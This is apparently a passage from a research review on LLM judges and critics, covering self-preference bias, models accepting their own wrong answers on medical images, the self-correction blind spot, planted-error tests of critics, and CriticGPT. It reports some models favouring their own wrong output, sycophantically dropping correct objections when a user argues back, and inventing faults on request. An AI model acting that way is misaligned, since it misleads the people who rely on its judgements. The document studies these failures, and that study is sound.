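*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the second problem by using competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, all with answers a program can check. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The prompt did not say which model wrote which answer. Each model judged every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not count as a preference for its own work.

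Models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. When exactly one of the two mathematics answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Weaker models generally made this mistake less often.

Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong when it disagrees with its opponents. Suppose they disagree on 100 questions, and the judge's own answer is right on 95 of them. If the judge picks its own answer on 90 of those 95 and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong, then 96% of its choices for itself are justified (90 of 94), even though it picks 80% of its own wrong answers.

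Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and that models trained to reason at length did so even less often. Even the 86% figure doesn't establish favouritism. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and it might have made the same mistake when judging answers from two other models.

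### A control for judges that are only guessing

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse, and asked the judge to choose again. The measure is then:

self-preference = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer

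On a set of everyday requests, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B gave an average probability of 49.8% to its own worse answers and 50.0% to other models' worse answers, so its judgements were no better than chance. Without the second figure as a control, the first could be mistaken for a bias towards its own work.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows how much individual judges differed.

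| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, knowledge questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

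Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference on news summaries. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this reversal depends partly on GPT-5's judgements.

On mathematics, the control removed 99% of self-preference on average, but only because judges whose self-preference fell below zero offset those that kept a clear bias. The average therefore understates how much remained in the larger models. Qwen2.5-72B kept more than a third of its original figure, although it had answered only 20 of the questions wrong.

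A judge might also prefer its own wrong answer to another model's because it still rates its own as correct and the other as incorrect. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so some large models probably prefer their own answers partly because of the wording or style of the argument. Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the remaining bias, and tended to increase it in Qwen models.

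### Answers without a key

For open-ended answers, researchers first have to decide which ones are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, and a choice counted only if the model made it again when the order of the two answers was swapped.

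Some models choose firmly more often than others, whoever wrote the answers, so the researchers measured a baseline for how often each judge firmly chose a designated answer when it had written neither of the two. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias.

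A model can show no measured bias without being impartial. Llama 3.2 3B firmly chose its own answer in only 0.7% of cases, and the designated answer in the baseline equally rarely, because its choice almost always changed with the order of the answers. The pairs treated as equal are also only roughly equal. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If both undervalue something LongCat does well, LongCat's preference for its own answers will look like bias.

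Judging answers on separate criteria can reduce self-preference. When the researchers had biased judges choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, and then took the majority choice, the bias fell by 31.5% on average. But in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) still found self-preference on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against lists of criteria. One small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong bias. Self-preference was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify than most.

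*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need to match answers for quality by holding each answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them, without seeing which model had written each one. The main measure compares the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

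All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows six of them.

| Judge | Places its own answer higher by | Average score, compared with outside judges | Competing answers it ranks below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 places | +0.67 | 73.7% |
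| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 places | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competing answers, yet scored it 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did. Both can happen when a model scores all answers strictly. For example, if outside judges give Terra's answer 4.5, and Terra gives it 3.75 but its rivals 3.5, Terra's answer still comes first. With Terra as the scorer, a loop that stops at a fixed score might run longer than it should, while one that picks the best of several models' answers would usually pick Terra's.

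Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges ranked them about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 places is close to the maximum possible for it. The two Qwen models ranked their own answers low, though still higher than the other judges did. A simple win rate would have made Opus look like the most biased judge and the Qwen models the least.

Hiding the names did little to prevent the bias. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, the bias averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the five criteria also made little difference. Judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses.

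That response could sometimes be justified. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' ratings, so the outside judges' average is a second opinion rather than a measure of quality. Each outside judge also moved its own answer up, which pushed the others down and slightly enlarged the measured bias.

### Accepting one's own errors on medical images

When a model in a loop ranks its own answer too high, this does no harm if the answer is right, but accepting a wrong answer is more damaging. *Verification Mirage* measured how often this happens in six small open vision-language models, which take images as well as text, using five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its answer was correct. On average the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were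 wrong.

The high acceptance rate could simply mean that these verifiers were lenient with every model's answers. To test this, the researchers collected 122,364 judgments by having all six models judge wrong answers from all six, without indicating which model had written each answer. They then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were.

After these adjustments, the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself, depending on the model. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

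A smaller test used 1,200 answers, half of them right. Models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. They also accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers, so some of the effect is a general tendency to favour their own output, whether or not it is right. The extra 7.1 points for wrong answers (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0) came largely from Gemma-4, where the difference was 26 points. In three of the six models, the difference was close to zero or negative.

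To test whether seeing the proposed answer misled the verifier, the researchers had each model solve the question again without it. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Solving again corrected only 8.3% of a sample of 1,503 wrong answers. Accepting an answer whenever the second attempt agreed with it raised the false acceptance rate to 83–95%, depending on the dataset.

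In Gorbett and Jana's tests, solving a problem again was the most useful check, but a different model did the solving. Here the same model looked at the same image and mostly made the same mistake. It could not favour an answer it was not shown, so much of the false acceptance probably comes from a persistent misreading of the image. Marking the relevant region or cropping the image to it did not reliably help either, as models accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

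### A repair that asks a narrower question

The researchers then designed MirageCheck, a check that the same model runs in several separate contexts. For example, the verifier may have accepted "left lung" as the answer to where a shadow lies on a chest X-ray.

1. The model answers the question again without seeing "left lung". Suppose it now answers "right lung". This is the rival answer.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side of the chest is the shadow?"
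3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and the new question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports, and the original acceptance stands only if it picks "left lung".

The rival determines what the model checks for, but it does not count as a vote against the first answer. Across all models and datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. MirageCheck uses about nine calls to the model per answer, but extra computation alone does not explain the gain. In a test on two datasets, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76%.

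MirageCheck also rejects more right answers than ordinary verification does. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, it cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72.5% to 40.3%, but the share of right answers accepted fell from 85.2% to 68.6%. If 40% of a generator's answers are right, the odds formula from the theory section implies that MirageCheck would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from about 44% to 53%, so nearly half would still be wrong.

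A five-round loop used these verdicts to guide revision. In each round, a fresh verifier judged the current answer and passed its verdict and explanation to the generator. With ordinary verification, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong at the end and accepted by the verifier. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

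With MirageCheck, accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began. The verifier accepted 42.7% of initially wrong answers in at least one round while they were still wrong, down from 87.7%. MedGemma was the exception, with this share rising on three of the five datasets. Better verification prevented the overall loss in accuracy but didn't produce a gain, because the models rarely found a better answer when they looked again after a rejection.

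The exact rates may not carry over to other tasks. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### The same error in a different role

A model may also overlook an error that it knows how to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. In one example, the model ended its answer right after the inserted claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but it corrected the same claim when it appeared in the user's message.

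Tsui ran the test on trivial questions, on GSM8K problems with planted errors and on harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions. The measure, which Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot, compares how often the model still reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative loss in accuracy when an error is in its own answer instead of the user's message, not the share of errors it misses. For example, a model that recovers 60% of the time after a user's error and 21% of the time after the same error in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

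Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own answers. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. The word contains no information about the mistake, so the models must already have been able to find it.

However, every answer in this test contained an error. Someone running a real loop would not know which answers need a "Wait", and adding it to right answers could make some of them wrong. Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest this is a serious risk, because models asked to review a right answer often changed it to a wrong one.

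Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. A typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data contains no words that might signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits DeepSeek-R1's results in the planted-error tests by Silver and colleagues.

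Tsui also compared the internal activity of two small models when the error was in their own answer and when it was in the user's message. Shifting their activity toward the pattern for errors in the user's message made them correct more of their own errors. The word "Wait" barely shifted their activity in that direction, so it probably works in another way.

These results don't show that a model recognises and protects its own writing, because the models had not written the errors. Moving an error from the model's answer to the user's message also changes the task from continuing an answer to replying to someone. When the mistakes were the models' own, presenting them as the user's led the models to catch only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing the role can therefore help models catch some errors they missed, but in these tests they still missed most of their own.

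### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

After a critic finds an error, the generator still has to accept the correction. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested whether models resist good corrections to their own drafts. It used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or putting a title in double angle brackets.

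Four mid-sized models wrote the drafts. A program identified drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation, which described the text only as "a draft response". Neither model was told that the program had approved the edit.

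| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejects the fix | Other model rejects the fix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 points |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 points |

A positive difference would mean that authors resisted corrections to their own work. The overall difference was −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no detectable resistance. An earlier test with 27 drafts found a difference of exactly zero.

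The four author models rejected fixes at almost the same rate, while the rate for the comparison models ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. The differences between rows therefore mostly reflect how strict the comparison models were. A strict comparison model could also hide some of an author model's resistance to fixes, so the result is less certain than the interval suggests. Having every other model family judge each draft would give a fairer baseline.

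When models rejected a good fix to their own drafts, 38 of the 39 reasons they gave cited a flaw in the fix, such as spoiling the rhyme of a limerick. The other was a preference for the original. This is weak evidence about motive, since a model that favoured its own draft could also find a flaw to mention.

Self-preference could plausibly appear in judgements of quality but not in the IFEval test. A judge that compares its own medical answer with a rival's is choosing between two different texts, and a preference for its own style can affect the choice. In the IFEval test, both versions were the author model's own draft apart from one small edit, so that preference would favour neither version much.

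The edit also identified the problem, which is the hardest part of the critic's job. A missing title is a slip that the author can confirm by rereading the request, but an author who misreads an X-ray may make the same mistake each time. The low self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found on instruction-following criteria fits this explanation.

A general readiness to accept suggestions could also explain the result. The author models accepted about 85% of the edits, but all the edits were good, so a model that accepts almost anything would have done just as well. In a real loop, such a model would also accept bad advice that turns right answers into wrong ones. Testing the same models on harmful edits would show whether they can tell good edits from bad ones.

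## Tests of what written critiques find, miss and invent

In the revision test by Guey and Bougault, a program found each fault. In a real loop, the critic has to find the faults itself, and it can miss some, report faults that don't exist, or drop a valid objection when the answer's author disagrees. Even a correct critique doesn't improve the answer if the generator fails to act on it.

### Planting errors and counting them

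Most tests of critics use planted errors. Researchers take a finished text, insert faults, and record what and where they are. They then ask a critic to review the altered copy and compare its comments with their list. Recall is the share of planted faults that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its comments that identify a real fault. A combined measure, F1, is high only when both are high:

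F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a document has five planted faults and the critic makes eight comments, two of which match a planted fault, its recall is 40%, its precision is 25% and its F1 is about 31%. The true precision may be higher, because some of the other six comments could describe real faults that were already in the document. Reporting only recall avoids this problem but favors critics that complain about everything. It is better to also have the critic review an unaltered copy, and to have experts or other models judge each complaint.

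Planted errors often contradict the text around them, as the altered overtime rate does in Eliza's problem, which can make them easier to find than a model's own errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one language model to write errors and another to filter them, and they warn that errors produced this way may also lean towards mistakes that language models readily notice. Of the 40 errors they checked by hand, 33 were valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

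*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares how often models fix planted and naturally occurring problems when given a flawed response and no feedback. A large model fixed 86.3% of the planted problems but only 70% of the natural ones, while a smaller model fixed 42.7% and 26%, respectively. These rates depend on the model's ability to fix a problem as well as to find it.

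Researchers can also make planted faults harder to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, first planted errors so basic that the test soon became too easy for leading models. In later versions, Litvak also deleted text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

### Flaws a model detects but does not describe

Saunders and colleagues suggested in 2022 that models could detect flaws they did not put into words. To test this, they had a model write two answers to a question and compared two ways of choosing between them. One used the model's score for whether each answer contained a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

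Choosing answers by score worked better than choosing them by written critique for summaries and logic formulas, but worse for addition and reading comprehension. A model that scores answers accurately without writing a good critique may not have identified a specific flaw that it left out. Saunders and colleagues point out that it could recognise the writing style of a labeler who often makes mistakes, and mark the summary down without identifying what is wrong with it.

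*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewer, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, that keeps a log while it reads a research paper and then writes a review. On 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion, it caught 27% of the errors, more than any competing system. Some of the errors it missed were in its log but not in its review, so a loop that passes only the final review to the generator would lose them.

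### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

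The contractors then ranked several model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug. Because they knew of at least one real problem in the code, they could tell which critiques had caught it. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

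For comparison, OpenAI paid experienced contractors to review the same code. They could run it and look things up, and typically took about 50 minutes. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer mainly because their reviews were shorter, and then because of gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that better human reviewers surely exist.

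Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, but they preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Some drop is unsurprising, since most of CriticGPT's training used inserted bugs. The natural errors were also easier for the human reviewers because a person had already caught them once.

CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT did. When contractors edited its critiques, they often deleted comments. The edited reviews contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's and were more thorough than those people wrote without help.

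The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, and the more likely it was to include a false one. OpenAI controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and keeping the one with the highest total:

total = predicted rating + m × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has a predicted rating of 5.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a rating of 4.1 and criticises five. With m = 0, the first scores higher. With m = 0.5 added for each criticised passage, the totals are 6.0 and 6.6, so the second does. Raising m catches more bugs but also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for people who rate training data. An automatic loop may need a lower one, because nobody removes bad comments and needless revision can spoil a correct answer.

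The critic also worked outside code. OpenAI ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique did so for 6% of flawless-rated answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem, and reading a critique may sway a reviewer.

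### Newer critics on research papers and code

By late 2025, several groups were planting errors in whole research papers, which are much longer than the code CriticGPT reviewed. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 alter machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. Five models then each listed the passages they judged most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, but its top three passages included the error only 19.2% of the time, and its top ten 39.1%.

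Nguyen and colleagues report higher detection rates for newer models in a test on 24 papers from eight fields. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview, a program that sends the model one passage at a time with a running summary of the paper, raised this to 71.6%. The program found 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small changes to equations. Nguyen and colleagues think it did better than the single prompt mainly because it made more comments. The rates are not directly comparable with those in *FLAWS*, which used different errors and counted at most ten passages.

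Pooling the errors found by six models in OpenAIReview raised the share found to 83.3%. In Litvak's test, with 100 errors in ten psychology papers, GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and all the systems together found 93. But running the same model three times found no additional errors. This fits the theory that copies of one model miss the same errors, while different models miss partly different ones.

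Pooled critiques take longer to read. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking wrote 3,641 comments in total, or 364 per paper before removing duplicates. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning made 704 comments and found 66 errors, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 and found 52. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about whether the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that they were missing. A critic can catch a wrong number that contradicts another number in the paper, but noticing a missing statement requires knowing what the paper should contain.

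Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, separated the effects of the model, the prompt and the tools. They planted 357 errors, ranging from typos to contradictions of the paper's own abstract, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the other gave 978 lines of detailed instructions for checking each kind of statement. The table also includes Claude Code, an agent that runs the Claude model and can execute programs, and Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines several models with compulsory checks. The columns for each type of error cover only the astrophysics papers.

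| Critic | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | Other | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9% | 79.1% | 55.0% | 58.1% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
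| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

Inability to see the errors does not explain all of the low rates for the short prompt. A referee may reasonably leave a typo out of a report, and the long prompt specified what to look for. The long prompt also led Claude Code to write 21 Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers. It wrote none with the short prompt, although it had the same tools.

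The benefit of outside information is clearest for citation errors, because a critic often cannot tell from a paper alone whether the paper misreports a source. Skepthical was required to fetch and read the cited papers, and it found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers but never did, and it found 26.7%.

Skepthical lost this advantage on machine learning, where it found 53.3% of the citation errors and GPT-5.5 found 57.8% using the long prompt and without looking anything up. Anyone who knew the field could catch more of these errors, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and the models' recall of that literature also seems better. Skepthical's overall lead also depends on which prompt GPT-5.5 gets. With a shorter version of the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, within the margin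 of error of Skepthical's 70.6%.

The best single critics in these 2026 tests found between 70% and 81% of planted errors in papers. In Pandit and colleagues' tests of olympiad proofs, GPT-5 rejected about 79% of wrong steps. It is uncertain how often the same critics find natural errors, because nobody has a complete list of those errors for a set of papers.

For code, the reasons for missed faults are clearer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined cases in which a model accepted wrong code. In 37% of them, the model overlooked faulty behaviour, such as a missing check for empty values that the task explicitly required. In another 32%, it did not know that the function needed particular elements from the surrounding project. A better model could catch the overlooked faults, but it would need access to the rest of the project to identify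 the elements the function needed.

### A second review in a fresh session

Getting a second review by starting a new session takes little effort. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each of the 30 items contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song ran each kind of review three times, and a program matched the comments to the errors by location and wording. The table gives averages from the corrected version of the study.

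| Review | What the critic saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artefact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The artefact and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

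The fresh session beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after adjusting for multiple comparisons). It did not reliably beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26), and its lead over a fresh session that also saw the original request was uncertain (p = 0.057). The second review in the same session produced about as many comments per artefact as the first (5.5 versus 5.6), but fewer of them matched a planted error.

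Song made stronger claims in the first version of the study, from March 2026, including that the fresh session ranked above the other reviews in all three runs. It did so only in the first run, where its F1 was 37.2%. Its F1 fell to 25.0% in the second run and 23.7% in the third, where it tied with the repeated review. Song also withdrew claims that the fresh session outperformed a single same-session review on particular kinds of artefact and error, along with figures wrongly attributed to Tsui's study of the self-correction blind spot.

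The correction excludes the third run of single same-session reviews because 92% of the fault descriptions in its records appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited model output. That run had the lowest F1 of the three, 19.4%, and including it would make the fresh session's lead over all the other reviews statistically significant.

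Even the remaining result could instead be due to language, because Claude reviewed in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the others. English may have helped it reason, but the matching program compared its comments with Korean descriptions and may have missed some correct matches. The test also does little to show whether a fresh session avoids the generator's misunderstandings, because Song added the errors to the artefacts deliberately.

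The study's own paper provides one example of natural errors. A fresh session reviewed a draft and found 15 problems, including numbers in the abstract that disagreed with the tables. It missed wrong or invented author names in seven of the 15 references. A later session found them when asked to check the references. The narrower task may have mattered as much as the fresh context.

### Critics that agree with the author

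Sycophancy can soften a critique even when the critic has read the work correctly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked AI assistants of the time for feedback on the same texts while changing what the user said about them. The assistants gave more favourable feedback when the user claimed to like the text and less favourable feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

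The messages in an automatic loop can contain the same cues, even though there is no user to please. The generator may end its draft with "I have checked every step, and this is correct", and the loop may introduce the draft to the critic with "here is my solution". The critic then receives an author's favourable opinion along with the work.

Critics can also retract an objection when someone argues back. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, collected multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers, each with its own reasoning. They then tested one of the models in two ways: either a user replied to its answer with the other model's answer, or it saw both answers side by side and chose the more accurate. The model's original answer was correct in about half the cases, so always keeping it would not have scored well.

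The models adopted the opposing answer more often when it came as a user's reply. Detailed reasoning made that answer more persuasive, even when the reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual remarks such as "The answer should be C" swayed the models more than formally worded critiques did, though the remarks gave little or no reason.

The same thing can happen in a loop that lets the generator answer its critic. Suppose a critic correctly objects to $18 for Christina's gift bags, and the generator responds with a paragraph arguing that the absentees must be subtracted first. The critic receives this reply in the user turn and may withdraw its objection. The loop would then record agreement and stop. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest showing both answers side by side to a judge in a new session instead of asking the critic to respond, though a judge that shares the misreading would still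 choose $18.

In debates among several models, labels showing which answers are a model's own provide another cue. Choi, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels. Song cites one of their results, for a single model on the knowledge test MMLU. The rate at which the model switched to another debater's answer, minus the rate at which it kept its own, fell from 0.608 to 0.024. If the model always did one or the other, it switched in about 80% of disagreements with the labels and 51% without them.

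Loops that pass whole transcripts between models usually contain such labels, for example "your previous answer" or "the reviewer's answer". They are easy to remove, and removing them makes a model less likely to choose an answer because of who gave it. But even without the labels, switching half the time is not evidence that the model can identify the right answer.

### Faults supplied on request

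Asking a model for faults presupposes that the answer has some. Saunders and colleagues trained a model that wrote a critique whenever they asked for one, even of a perfect answer. They therefore also trained it to do two checks: before the critique, it estimated whether the answer had any flaw, and afterwards it estimated whether the critique was valid and helpful. A loop that only tells a model to find problems has neither check. Given such a prompt, GPT-3.5 reported a mistake in its correct answer to the yogurt problem.

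If the generator improves and the critic stays the same, invented faults become a larger share of the critic's objections. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 40 of 100 answers are wrong, it makes 32 justified objections and 12 unjustified ones. If only 10 are wrong, it makes 8 justified objections and 18 unjustified ones, so more than two thirds of its objections are unjustified.

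Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on copies of the papers without planted errors. For every system except two small specialised models, fewer than 9% of the complaints about astrophysics papers were clearly false. On machine learning papers, the rate was higher for the single models with the long prompt, at 11.5% to 22.7%. The scoring was lenient, because a model first removed vague or debatable complaints and the count left out ambiguous cases.

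Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues. The check on these complaints used Skepthical's own mathematics module, so that module's mistakes could have affected the figures. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about letting a loop revise a derivation because a critic says it is wrong.

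Models that review code show the same tendency. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models given a precise task description and a correct program often concluded that the program failed to meet the requirements. More elaborate prompts could make these wrong rejections more common. A few apparent false alarms are justified, however. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, models rejected some programs that had passed their tests but were in fact faulty.

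Asking more models to check an alleged fault does not always reveal that it is false. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that would have let attackers decrypt messages by watching how the software handled malformed ones. More than 80 agents, including some assigned to refute the finding, all endorsed it. One practical test then showed that the flaw did not exist. The paper also notes that the curl software project permanently closed its reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

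User opinions were more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues released OpenAIReview to the public, and its comments received 407 votes in favour and 283 against. A model classified the downvoted comments by the likely reason for the vote. It attributed 38.5% to false alarms, 17.3% to trivial complaints and 22.3% to correct points that the author had dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so we cannot tell from the votes how often the system was wrong.

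### Correct critiques that go unused

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use good feedback when they don't have to find their own errors. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, and wrote feedback on what had gone wrong. A filter hid the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The solving model then tried again, up to ten times, and could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. It did not retry questions it had answered correctly, so accuracy could not fall.

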